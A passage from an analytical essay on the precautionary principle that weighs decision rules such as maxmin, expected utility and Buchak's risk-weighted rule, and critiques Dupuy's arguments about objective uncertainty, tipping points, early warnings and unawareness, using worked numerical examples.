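The maxmin rule can lead people to reverse their choices when they learn something. Suppose someone bets on "black or yellow" and then hears that the ball is not yellow. If the person updates every distribution in the set, the chance of black now lies between 0 and two-thirds, and the chance of red between one-third and 1. The person would now prefer the bet on "red or yellow". Both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow, so the person could foresee regretting the original choice in every case where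 it mattered. An agency that reviews its measures as science develops could make and abandon plans in the same way. Theorists can avoid this by restricting the set of probabilities, but only if they know in advance what information will arrive and when.

Godard (2026), in *On the Precautionary Principle*, recalls another danger that he and colleagues described two decades earlier: the sooner officials consider a potential hazard, the more severe it seems and the stricter their measures become. The maxmin rule could easily have this effect. Early estimates often vary widely, and an official who sees a range of 0.1% to 10% this year and 0.1% to 3% in five years will hold back now and proceed then. That may be sensible for one technology, but a government that screened hundreds early would restrict many that later proved harmless.

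### The precautionary effect

Godard picks out two formal results from the French debate. One of them can be derived within Savage's framework. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich asked whether the prospect of better science is a reason to cut back on a suspect product now or to wait.

In their model, people consume amounts *c*₁ and *c*₂ of a free good in two periods. The good may be toxic, and a fraction δ of what they consume in the first period stays toxic in the second. The damage is *x*(δ*c*₁ + *c*₂), where *x* is unknown at first. Before choosing *c*₂, people receive scientific news about *x* and update their beliefs. They maximise

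*u*(*c*₁) + E[*v*(*c*₂ − *x*(δ*c*₁ + *c*₂))]

Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that hold the same beliefs today, one of which expects better information later. That society can adjust its later consumption to the danger, which makes it better off on average and gives it less reason to be careful now. But its later exposure will also depend more on what it learns, so its future is more variable. People who save more when their income becomes less predictable will respond by consuming less of the potentially harmful good now. This response is the *precautionary effect*.

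Which response is stronger depends on the shape of *v*. Economists measure *absolute risk aversion* by A = −*v*″/*v*′, and *absolute prudence*, the strength of the motive to save against future risks, by P = −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information reduces consumption now if and only if

P ≥ 2A

The result holds for small risks and for risks with only two possible levels of damage. It also holds for a family of utility functions that economists often use, in which the inverse of A is linear in consumption. For any other utility function, better information reduces early consumption in some cases and raises it in others.

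With constant relative risk aversion γ, A is γ/*c* and P is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. When γ is exactly 1, better information makes no difference. Published estimates of γ ranged from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high returns on shares required a value of about 30. If γ is that high, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume *more* now.

In a numerical example by Gollier and colleagues, news changes the probability of high damage from 50% to either 70% or 30%. With γ at 0.5, the best level of early consumption is 10 without the news and 4 with it. It falls below 2 if people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. With γ at 2 and no such restriction, the best level is higher with the news than without it.

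The further fall from 4 to below 2 comes from irreversibility, which economists had studied since 1974. Suppose that in the payoff table, waiting a year would let scientists establish whether the technology is safe, but would reduce the value of a safe technology from 100 to 90. Waiting then has an expected utility of 90 − 40*p*, so it beats proceeding at once if *p* is above about 0.9%. Without the chance to learn, the threshold was 3.7%.

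This is all orthodox Bayesian reasoning, and it depends on learning. Dupuy believes research cannot reduce the uncertainty about a new catastrophe. If he is right, the precautionary effect and the value of waiting both disappear.

### Ignoring options because the science is disputed

Claude Henry and Marc Henry (2002), in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle*, thought this Bayesian interpretation was mistaken because the official texts refer to a lack of knowledge, not to the expectation that someone will fill the gap. They therefore began with a set of scientific theories that may assign different probabilities to the same event.

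They call an event *scientifically unambiguous* if it has the same probability under all the theories. An action is unambiguous if its results depend only on such events. For example, the chance of a catastrophe might be 1% under one theory and 5% under another, while the chance that the outcome will be either bad or catastrophic is 50% under both. An insurance policy that pays for either outcome is then unambiguous, but one that pays only for the catastrophe is not.

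They define a "non-precautionary" planner, who maximises expected utility but considers only unambiguous alternatives to business as usual. This planner represents an official who refuses to act until the science is conclusive. They prove that such planning is suboptimal for a wide class of preferences, including maxmin expected utility. They acknowledge that the proof is trivial, because a planner who ignores some of the options cannot do better than one who considers them all, and may do worse. Their real contribution is the definition, which gives "lack of scientific certainty" an exact meaning.

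Suppose proceeding is business as usual in the payoff table. Holding back changes the outcome by −40 if the technology is safe and by +1,050 if it is catastrophic. If theories put the probability of catastrophe between 5% and 50%, holding back is better under every theory, with an expected gain of 14.5 at 5% and 505 at 50%. But because the theories disagree about the probability, the non-precautionary planner excludes holding back from consideration and proceeds.

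The result depends heavily on what counts as business as usual. If business as usual means holding back, and all the theories put the danger between 0.1% and 3%, the same planner will refuse to proceed even though every theory favours proceeding. The theorem is therefore an argument against letting a scientific dispute settle the choice by default, and it can support a new technology as easily as a restriction.

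Henry and Henry make a similar point with a country that burns only coal. It can switch to gas, fund research into carbon-free electricity, or do both. All the theories give the same probability that carbon dioxide seriously affects the climate, but they give different probabilities that the research will succeed. A non-precautionary planner considers gas and ignores research. Yet even for a planner averse to ambiguity, adding research to the switch is worthwhile if it costs less than the damage from gas emissions multiplied by the lowest probability that the climate effect is real and the research succeeds. If that damage is 1,000 and the probability is 10% or 20%, depending on the theory, the research is worth up to 100.

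Someone has to decide which theories belong in the set. For climate change, Henry and Henry rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose 2001 report projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. The panel could not assign probabilities to this range, but its procedures kept out "maverick prophecies".

Tallon (2026), in *Discussion of "Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle"*, credits that paper with defining scientific knowledge independently of anyone's preferences. He suggests further work on how to establish the bounds of that knowledge in practice and how to combine the preferences of people who react differently to ambiguity. Establishing the bounds is probably the harder problem for new technologies, because few have a panel of comparable authority, and a single eccentric theory in the set can make almost any action ambiguous.

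Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, accept ambiguity aversion as a possible economic basis for precaution, alongside irreversibility and the precautionary effect. They also warn that interest groups may exploit missing evidence and that governments can use the principle for protectionism. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts*, see a benefit in limiting such discretion. If a society has to delegate environmental decisions to people with biased beliefs, capping their early actions can improve welfare. Precaution would then guard against biased decision-makers, which is useful even if nobody has settled how a perfectly rational official should treat uncertainty.

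### When the worst case should decide

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin, but only for special situations. He imagines a choice between two options. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each outcome is, the second option seems clearly better.

Gardiner takes his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. Precaution should follow maximin if:

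- there are no reliable probabilities
- people care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options have outcomes that people could hardly accept

He adds that the threats must be realistic, and he thinks climate change and genetically modified crops are both good cases for the rule.

These conditions remove the most absurd results of maximin. If the catastrophe is worth 49, the official would lose only one point and has no unacceptable outcome to avoid. In the original table, Gardiner's principle would support holding back only if the official had no reliable estimate of the danger and thought 100 hardly better than the guaranteed 50.

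The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, objects that the argument risks being trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they can do so at almost no cost. Real precautions are seldom that cheap. Rapid cuts in emissions would probably raise energy prices, and with them unemployment and poverty, so it is implausible that people care "very little" about what they would give up. Gardiner argues that climate change qualifies because the costs are manageable, especially compared with the potential damage. But manageable costs can still matter a great deal, and comparing them with the damage comes close to the cost-benefit reasoning that maximin was supposed to replace.

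The requirement that threats be realistic is also a problem, because people can hardly call a threat unrealistic without judging how likely it is. Gardiner can answer that sorting threats into credible and incredible ones takes less knowledge than assigning each a probability. That is true, but the result then depends on how credible someone decides a threat must be to count. Sunstein notes that genetically modified crops now look like a badly dated example.

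*There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a different objection. It uses precautionary practices in navigation to argue that precaution takes many forms, that nobody can rank these forms from weak to strong, and that together they match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle does.

Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, has come to accept maximin in a few cases. In *Maximin* (2020), he still calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, but he lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favour eliminating the worst case, either because it is fairly likely or because it is so bad that even a tiny probability gives a large expected loss. Another is a "fat tail", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The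 last is Knightian uncertainty, the only one of the four in which officials lack probabilities and so have a distinct reason to use maximin. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argues that the rule may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic.

His later paper further limits the cases in which maximin is useful. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, officials can approve it without knowing any probabilities. Maximin helps them only when the range is too wide to settle whether to approve the regulation.

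Sunstein himself raises the main difficulty for this defence, which is that a technology may offer an unknown chance of a "miracle" as well as of a catastrophe. He mentions that eliminating every worst case from artificial intelligence could deprive people of gains in health, safety and income. If a safe technology in the payoff table were worth a million instead of 100, an official following maximin would still hold back. Sunstein's defence is therefore most convincing when the possible benefits are modest, which is close to Gardiner's condition about gains.

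The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that precaution does not need unknown probabilities at all. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that people may reasonably give worse outcomes extra weight even if they know the odds. In her theory, a person starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that improvement. If *r* squares the probability, the two options in the table are worth:

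- proceed: −1,000 + 1,100(1 − *p*)²
- hold back: 50 + 10(1 − *p*)²

The official now holds back if *p* is above about 1.9%, instead of 3.7%. A large enough benefit can still justify the danger. When a decision affects people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, such as future generations, Buchak thinks policymakers should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude.

In a later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that this kind of risk avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than aversion to ambiguity. If she is right, economists could justify strong precautions without Knight's distinction, so it matters less whether they abandoned it.

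### What the rules still need

The rules disagree less often than one would expect from the debate. The table below shows the choice under each rule for three ranges of expert estimates. Where a rule needs a single probability or a set of weights, the two ends of the range count equally.

| Rule | What it needs besides the payoffs | 0.1–3% | 0.1–6% | 0.1–10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | one probability | proceed | proceed | hold back |
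| Maximin | nothing | hold back | hold back | hold back |
| Minimax regret | nothing | hold back | hold back | hold back |
| Better on every estimate | a range | proceed | no answer | no answer |
| Maxmin expected utility | a range | proceed | hold back | hold back |
| Smooth model, averse to ambiguity | probabilities, weights and a degree of aversion | proceed | depends on the aversion | hold back |
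| Buchak's rule, with squared probabilities | one probability and an attitude to risk | proceed | hold back | hold back |

Maxmin expected utility and ordinary expected utility lead to different choices only in the middle column, where the experts' average estimate is below 3.7% but their highest is above it. Keeping uncertainty apart from risk may therefore change few decisions in much ordinary regulation.

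If the catastrophe is valued at −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, the threshold probability of catastrophe falls from 3.7% to about one in 25,000. An official who follows the maxmin rule will then proceed only if experts can rule out any higher probability. They rarely can for an unprecedented danger, so in practice the official makes the same choice as under maximin, and all the objections to maximin apply.

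Every rule also starts from a list of possible outcomes, so even maximin offers no protection against a catastrophe that nobody has thought to list. These theories also do not require uncertainty to be objective in Dupuy's sense. Henry and Henry suggest thinking of the world as having a single true probability for every event, which scientists do not know. That preserves Knight's distinction, but it still treats the uncertainty as a gap in knowledge, which Dupuy denies.

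## Uncertainty that research cannot remove

Dupuy's first charge depends on the difference between *epistemic uncertainty* and *objective uncertainty*. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in someone's knowledge, which learning more could in principle close. Dupuy sees objective uncertainty in new catastrophes, and no research could remove it.

Dupuy's example of objective uncertainty is the throw of a die. A die obeys the laws of mechanics, so a being with infinite powers of calculation could predict how it will land. Dupuy attributes people's uncertainty about the throw to their finitude, which no amount of research could remove, rather than just to gaps in their current knowledge.

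Dupuy and Grinbaum describe the same limit in chaotic systems, where a small error in the initial measurements grows into a large error in the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error is 100 times its original size, which takes about 13 days. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the instruments would add less than a week, so no realistic improvement would produce a useful forecast for next year.

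This is a reasonable use of the word "objective", but it does not put a danger beyond the reach of probability. A fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on any given side. Whether research can settle a question is a separate matter from whether anyone can give a probability for the answer:

| | Well-founded probability | No well-founded probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Research could settle it** | the top card of a shuffled pack, lying face down | the share of black balls in Ellsberg's urn |
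| **Research could not settle it** | the next throw of a die | a new catastrophe, according to Dupuy |

Dupuy therefore needs to show that research cannot settle whether new catastrophes will happen and that nobody can give them a probability. He supports the first claim by appealing to ecosystems, technical systems and the logic of prediction. For the second, he relies mainly on the idea that each catastrophe is a *singular event*, with no series of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

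A government that must decide next year cannot use an answer that will take thirty years to find, so for that decision the question is effectively unanswerable. The difference between a slow question and an unanswerable one matters only when officials decide whether to fund research or wait for its results.

### Tipping points

Dupuy's first argument is about ecosystems, which can absorb a great deal of damage but abruptly collapse or change into something else beyond a critical threshold, or *tipping point*. Far from the threshold, people can mistreat an ecosystem without visible consequences, so a cost-benefit analysis finds almost no cost. Dupuy thinks such an analysis is meaningless near the threshold, because people must avoid crossing it no matter what.

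This explains well why a long safe record can mislead people, but it does not show that the uncertainty is objective. Dupuy and Grinbaum write that if a complex system is "not fully specified or fully known", nobody can state in advance that it is free of catastrophes. That condition describes a gap in knowledge. The threshold is somewhere, and a person who understood the ecosystem well enough could say where, although the most conclusive test is to cross it.

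Suppose that a lake will collapse at some level of pollution between 100 and 200 units, with all points equally likely, and that pollution has reached 140 safely. The threshold must then lie within the remaining 60 units, so the next unit carries a risk of 1 in 60. For an upper limit *L* and a current level *x*, the risk of the next unit is

1 ÷ (*L* − *x*)

The risk from the next unit rises to 1 in 10 at a level of 190. An official can therefore give a probability for a collapse that has never happened, but that probability depends on the assumed upper limit. If the limit is 1,000 rather than 200, the risk from the next unit at 140 is only 1 in 860. The safe record does little to show which limit is right. A lake would reach 140 safely 60% of the time if the limit were 200 and 96% of the time if it were 1,000, so the record favours the higher limit by a factor of only 1.6.

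If each extra unit of pollution brings a benefit of 1 and a collapse would bring a loss of 300, the expected loss from the next unit is 5 under the lower limit and 0.35 under the higher one. A follower of Savage who initially gave the two limits equal weight would now put the risk at 1 in 140 and stop, since the expected loss of 2.1 exceeds the benefit. An official who uses maxmin expected utility would also stop. Both can reason about the threshold without knowing where it is, and neither has to avoid it "at any cost", because a benefit above 5 would justify the next unit even at a risk of 1 in 60.

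Uncertainty about a threshold can still do harm. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people are likely to cooperate less when they are less certain where the threshold is.

The shape of the distribution matters as much as its limit. In *Faut-il critiquer le principe de précaution ?*, Dupuy (2010) borrows a parable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A region in permanent fog contains ponds, lakes and oceans. A sailor sets out on one of them and cannot see the opposite shore until it is a day away. The sizes follow a *fractal* distribution, in which the average of all values above a given value is a constant multiple of that value. The distance the sailor should expect to have left therefore grows with the distance already travelled, and is greatest just before the shore appears. If the multiple is 2, a sailor who has travelled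 for 10 days should expect another 10, and one who has travelled for 100 days another 100.

If the lake's threshold follows such a distribution, starting at 100 with a multiple of 2, the probability that it lies above *x* is (100 ÷ *x*)². The risk of crossing it with the next unit is about 1 in 71 at 140 and 1 in 96 at 190. Each safe step lowers the risk of the next one, whereas it would raise that risk if all points were equally likely.

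Dupuy concludes that the more reason people have for optimism, the more they should be on their guard, because the end is probably near. But in the parable, the end gets farther away on average. A better argument for caution is that the damage may also grow. The risk of each step falls roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ *x*, so if the damage grows in proportion to *x*, as it might when a financial bubble inflates, the expected loss from each step stays about the same. If the damage grows faster, the expected loss rises even though the risk falls.

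The parable also weakens Dupuy's claim that probability does not apply to catastrophes, since he now gives floods, cyclones and financial crashes a probability distribution. In the same article, he writes that the precautionary principle's original mistake was to justify a new prudence by what people do or do not know, when the real justification is how enormous the stakes are. If he is right, the case for a new prudence does not depend on objective uncertainty.

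### Alarms before the threshold

Dupuy claims that in ecosystems, "the alarm signals go off only when it is too late". Ecologists and climate scientists have tested this claim by looking for statistical signs that a system is approaching a tipping point.

The most common sign is *critical slowing down*. As a system loses stability, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a simple model in which a deviation *y* shrinks at a rate α while random disturbances push it around. If scientists measure the system at intervals of Δ, each measurement depends on the last one:

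*y*ₙ₊₁ = φ*y*ₙ + *e*ₙ, where φ = e^(−αΔ)

Here *e*ₙ is random noise. At the tipping point, α reaches zero, so φ approaches 1. If the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, φ for daily measurements will rise from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance of the fluctuations will grow tenfold. Scientists can observe both changes without knowing where the threshold is.

Such an alarm came in time in at least one experiment, reported in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (Pace and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gradually added nutrients to a lake and stopped when statistical indicators passed preset limits. The algae soon declined, while a large bloom developed in a second lake, where they kept adding nutrients. Dupuy's claim therefore does not hold for all ecosystems.

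The researchers controlled the pressure on this lake, however, and could remove it at once. Du Plessis and colleagues list four assumptions behind the method:

- a slow change in conditions is destroying the stability of the system's current state
- random disturbances are small and have a simple structure
- the data are good enough and frequent enough
- conditions keep changing slowly and in a consistent direction

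Systems can tip in ways that violate these assumptions. A large random disturbance can push a system into another state while its current state is still stable, and rapid change can make it tip without crossing any such threshold. The same signals can also be false alarms, as Kéfi and colleagues showed in 2013, because they can precede changes that are not catastrophic.

Even if the assumptions about the tipping mechanism hold, scientists may be measuring the wrong thing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, study measurements that mix the part of a system that is about to tip with a part that remains stable. If *d* is the share of the distance to the tipping point that remains, the measured variance is approximately

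*A* ÷ √*d* + *B*

where *A* comes from the part that is losing stability and *B* from the stable part. Suppose scientists raise the alarm when the variance is 50% above its starting value. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 0, they do so after the system has covered 56% of the distance. If *B* is 10, the alarm comes after 98%. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal does not rule out an approaching transition.

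The method has had mixed results outside such models. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method failed to give beekeepers a usable warning of colony collapse. In 2023, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used early-warning signals to estimate when a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse, with a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095. That interval is narrow enough to justify concern but too wide for a government to know how long it can wait.

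Whether an alarm comes too late also depends on how quickly people can respond. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the quality of a warning without specifying a time horizon and the consequences of false alarms and missed events. A month's notice may be enough to stop adding fertiliser to a lake, but it is too short to replace a country's power stations. Dupuy's claim is most plausible for large systems that respond slowly, since people may have caused the collapse long before they see it.

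### Feedback and future discoveries

Dupuy attributes objective uncertainty in technical systems to *positive feedback*, in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Small accidents early in a technology's life can determine its whole development. He thinks such a history is impossible to foresee, even though it looks like fate to people living through it.

Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory, starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. The share of white balls eventually settles, but at the start every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Nobody could predict the final share by studying the urn more closely, which supports Dupuy's claim that the uncertainty is structural. But the final share has an exact probability distribution, so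 feedback does not make probability useless.

The forecast improves as the process continues. When the urn contains 70 white and 30 black balls, there is roughly a 95% chance that the final share of white will be between 61% and 79%, but by then one more ball hardly changes the share. David Collingridge described a similar dilemma for technology in 1980. People cannot foresee a technology's harms while it is easy to change, and by the time they can see them, changing it has become difficult and expensive. This is perhaps the most useful form of Dupuy's argument, because research can reduce the uncertainty but may do so only after it is too late to act.

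Dupuy's third argument rests on logic. If an event depends on knowledge that people will acquire only in the future, nobody can predict it now, because predicting the knowledge would mean already having it. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument earlier, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957).

The argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting that someone will make one. A medical researcher can think there is a 70% chance of a vaccine within ten years without knowing how it will work. For catastrophes, this means people may reasonably expect future technologies to be dangerous without being able to describe a danger whose mechanism nobody has discovered yet.

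Dupuy's example is a financial bubble. If investors learned that prices would crash on a certain day, they would sell before then, so the crash would come early and the prediction would be wrong. He attributes this to logic, not to any weakness of economics. He is right about a date that everyone believes, but a *probability* can be public and remain accurate. In a model that Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson published in 1982, investors know that a bubble may burst in any period, and they hold on because it grows quickly enough to compensate them for the risk. If the chance of a total loss is 5% a month and investors require an expected return of 1% a month, the bubble must grow by 6.3% in each month it survives, since 0.95 × 1.063 is about 1.01.

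Some exact public forecasts can also come true even though people react to them. Suppose a forecast of *d* minutes' delay on a motorway persuades some drivers to stay at home, so that the actual delay is 60 − 0.5*d* minutes. A forecast of 40 minutes then comes true, while a forecast of 60 leads to a delay of only 30. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such self-consistent forecasts exist under fairly general conditions. Dupuy can hardly deny that they exist, because his own alternative, which treats the future as fixed, depends on finding them.

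People's reactions create an uncertainty that natural science cannot remove. Dupuy and Grinbaum point out that climate models could not predict whether the planet would warm by 1.5 or 6 °C by 2100, and that half of this uncertainty came from not knowing which policies governments would adopt. More research on clouds would not settle that half, but governments can reduce it by choosing a policy and keeping to it.

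### What Breuer's theorem proves

In their paper on nanotechnology, Dupuy and Grinbaum also argue on mathematical grounds that a society cannot know with certainty where technological progress will take it or make any certain predictions about its own future. A society, its technology and its environment influence one another, so the society is part of the system it is trying to understand. Dupuy and Grinbaum cite a theorem by the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer, under which an observer inside a system can never have full information about the system's state.

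Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that observers cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system develops deterministically or randomly. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that the classical result holds because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

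Imagine a room with a lamp that is on or off and an observer whose entire memory is a single note, which reads either "on" or "off". The room, including the note, has four possible states, but the observer has only two. If the note reads "on", the observer cannot tell whether the lamp is on or the note is wrong. A larger memory would not help, because it would also increase the number of states the whole room can be in.

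The theorem applies to societies, since every society is part of the world it observes, but it is much too weak to support Dupuy and Grinbaum's conclusion. Breuer proved that observers cannot distinguish *all* states, and policymakers do not need to. They may want to know the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which is the same in a vast number of states of the world. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, proved a related result, that every observer has some properties it cannot observe perfectly. This is a strict condition, because a perfect observation must be correct for every state the observed system could be in. Neither result prevents an observer from making a good estimate.

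Breuer's theorem rules out little in practice. Astronomers live in the solar system and so cannot know its complete state, but they predict eclipses centuries ahead. Societies are harder to predict because people change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. The theorem would hold even if they never did, so it does not help explain this difficulty.

### Events that happen only once

Dupuy and Grinbaum call future catastrophes "a monster from the standpoint of classic distinctions", because the uncertainty about them is neither randomness, as in the throw of a die, nor merely a gap in knowledge. Whether a singular event can have a probability depends on how one interprets probability.

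The mathematician Richard von Mises would have agreed with Dupuy. He defined probability as the frequency of a result in a long series, so he thought it meaningless to speak of one person's probability of dying within a year. Under this definition, a unique catastrophe has no probability. Neither does tomorrow's rain, because no two days are exactly alike. Forecasters solve this by choosing a class of similar days, and the probability they get depends on which similarities they consider.

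Popper proposed in the 1950s that a probability is a *propensity*, the tendency of a physical arrangement to produce a result. A single radioactive atom can have a 50% propensity to decay within an hour, even if nobody ever observes another. This theory is awkward for Dupuy because it allows an uncertainty to be objective, probabilistic and about a single event at once. However, it does not help officials much, because nobody can determine the propensity of an arrangement that will exist only once without a well-tested theory from which to calculate it.

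People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can meaningfully assign one to a singular event, but it is hard to tell good estimates from bad ones. When Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Two shuttles had been lost in 135 flights by the time the programme ended in 2011, so the engineers were roughly right. They had been able to draw on the failures of earlier rockets and of individual parts.

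Forecasters can also test their judgement across a series of one-off events that have little in common. In tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people assign probabilities to hundreds of political events. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 5% to 200 such events, about ten should happen.

This test does not work for the dangers that matter most to Dupuy. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 1 in 10,000 chance would need tens of thousands of similar forecasts to show that the number is about right and not ten times too low. Skill at predicting elections may also tell us little about skill at predicting the collapse of civilisation. Singular events can therefore have probabilities, but for the rarest and least familiar ones nobody can check whether a number is accurate. This is a reason to use a range of probabilities, but it does not show that probability is inapplicable.

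### When research makes people less certain

Dupuy and Grinbaum expect any precautionary policy to include a demand for more research. They object that research sometimes increases uncertainty, because scientists discover new complexities. Dupuy and Grinbaum think this is common but give no example.

Climate projections have sometimes become more uncertain as research continued. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected warming of 1.0 to 3.5 °C between 1990 and 2100. The 2001 range that Henry and Henry relied on was much wider, largely because new scenarios assumed lower emissions of sulphur dioxide, which cools the planet. The panel also widened its likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 2–4.5 °C in 2007 to 1.5–4.5 °C in 2013, but narrowed it to 2.5–4 °C in 2021. The increase in uncertainty was real but temporary, so it does not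 show that the uncertainty was objective.

Dupuy and Grinbaum also claim that such an increase is "inconceivable" if uncertainty is epistemic. That is a mistake. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a dam is unsound. An inspection finds a crack in 95% of unsound dams and 5% of sound ones. If the inspectors find a crack, the chance that the dam is unsound becomes

(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 50%

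The official was fairly confident before the inspection and now has no idea. In about nine cases out of ten, the inspectors would find no crack and the estimate would fall to 0.3%, so the official should expect to become more certain on average. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning thus allows research to increase uncertainty in a particular case. Officials still have a good reason to fund it, since the inspection here might prevent a disaster by removing a false sense of security.

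Bayesian reasoning works less well if the inspectors discover a kind of failure that nobody had imagined. The official had only certain causes in mind when listing the possibilities as "sound" and "unsound", and so had given the new kind of failure no probability.

### Not knowing that one does not know

The precautionary principle applies when scientists are uncertain, so officials must know that an uncertainty exists before they can use it. But Dupuy argues that people may not know that they do not know something. He compares this to the blind spot in the eye, where people do not notice that they see nothing. In such cases, nobody can tell whether the conditions for using the principle are met. Dupuy concludes that if we apply the principle to itself, "it will invalidate itself before our eyes".

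He contrasts this situation with what he calls an axiom of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge: if I do not know *p*, then I know that I do not know *p*. Logicians call this *negative introspection* and write it as

¬K*p* → K¬K*p*

where K means "I know that" and ¬ means "not". Economists and computer scientists often assume it, but it is optional. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded modern epistemic logic with *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), rejected it. An engineer who wrongly believes that a bridge is safe shows why. The engineer does not know that the bridge is safe, because it isn't, but does not know about this ignorance either. An inspection could correct the mistake, so this is an ordinary epistemic uncertainty. Dupuy is therefore wrong that people must leave the framework of epistemic uncertainty to allow for ignorance of their own ignorance.

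The engineer has at least thought about whether the bridge is safe. It is harder to describe someone to whom a danger has never occurred, a condition that economists call *unawareness*. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that dropping negative introspection is not enough. They considered the usual models, in which a person has a list of possible states of the world and an event is a set of those states. They then set three plausible conditions:

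- People who are unaware of something do not know it, and do not know that they do not know it.
- Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing.
- People who are unaware of something are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose an official is unaware of a danger. The third condition implies that the official is also unaware of this unawareness. The first then implies that the official does not know that they do not know about the unawareness. But under the second, nobody ever knows about such an unawareness, so "the official does not know about the unawareness" is true in every possible state. These models normally assume that people know everything that is true in every state, so the official must know this too. This contradiction means that the official cannot be unaware of anything. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini also proved that even if we assume only that people know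 the logical consequences of what they know, anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all.

This result supports Dupuy better than the axiom he cites, because Savage's theory and competing theories rely on the same kind of list. None of them can represent an official who has never thought of a particular danger. Later theorists have built models that can. In a 2006 model by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, for example, people have different lists, some shorter than others. An outside analyst can use such a model to describe what an official has missed, but the official cannot use it to find the missing item.

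### Rules that need a trigger

People have been slow to guard against some real dangers because they did not know the dangers existed. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither toxic nor flammable. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that these gases could destroy ozone. Until then, an official who believed in precaution would have had no reason to apply it to them.

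This shows that the principle is incomplete, but not that it invalidates itself. A rule to call the fire brigade when you see smoke is still a good rule, even though it fails if nobody sees the smoke. Applying the principle to itself also seems to have the opposite effect to the one Dupuy describes. If officials are uncertain whether a serious danger exists, they are uncertain whether the principle applies. But under the principle, a lack of certainty about a serious danger is no reason to delay, so their doubt would count in favour of using it.

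That reply leads to another problem, which Dupuy raised in 2010. If unproven dangers are enough to justify precaution, prudence would also require us to allow for the possibility that God is a bloodthirsty tiger, since nobody has established otherwise. He thinks institutions avoid this absurdity only by demanding that science first confirm the risk, which turns precaution into prevention. But officials can require a mechanism and laboratory evidence without requiring proof. Molina and Rowland had both in 1974, well before anyone observed the damage over Antarctica. Officials who use this standard will still miss any danger for which nobody has such evidence.

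Every rule that depends on people recognising a danger before they act has this weakness. It affects prevention, cost-benefit analysis and maximin at least as much as precaution. Rules that apply to a whole category of products avoid part of the problem, because a company must test a new pesticide whether or not anyone suspects it is harmful. But the tests cover only the harms that regulators have thought of. In 1930, for example, chlorofluorocarbons would probably have done very well in any safety test.

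Like the precautionary principle, Dupuy's alternative applies only when a condition is met. People must have an image of the future that is catastrophic enough to be repulsive and "sufficiently credible to trigger the actions" that would prevent it. They cannot form an image of a catastrophe they have not thought of. This condition may even be harder to meet than the precautionary principle's, since officials can act on a hypothesis they doubt, but a doubtful image may not be credible enough to make anyone act.

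Dupuy and Grinbaum could answer that, instead of a fixed principle, they propose a continuous practice of asking about the future and revising predictions, which might reveal an unsuspected danger sooner. This practice is sensible, but people can follow it without treating the future as fixed. A government that follows the precautionary principle can also pay people to look for dangers that nobody has reported, and the European Commission already asks officials to review their measures as the science develops.

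## Judging a choice by how it turns out

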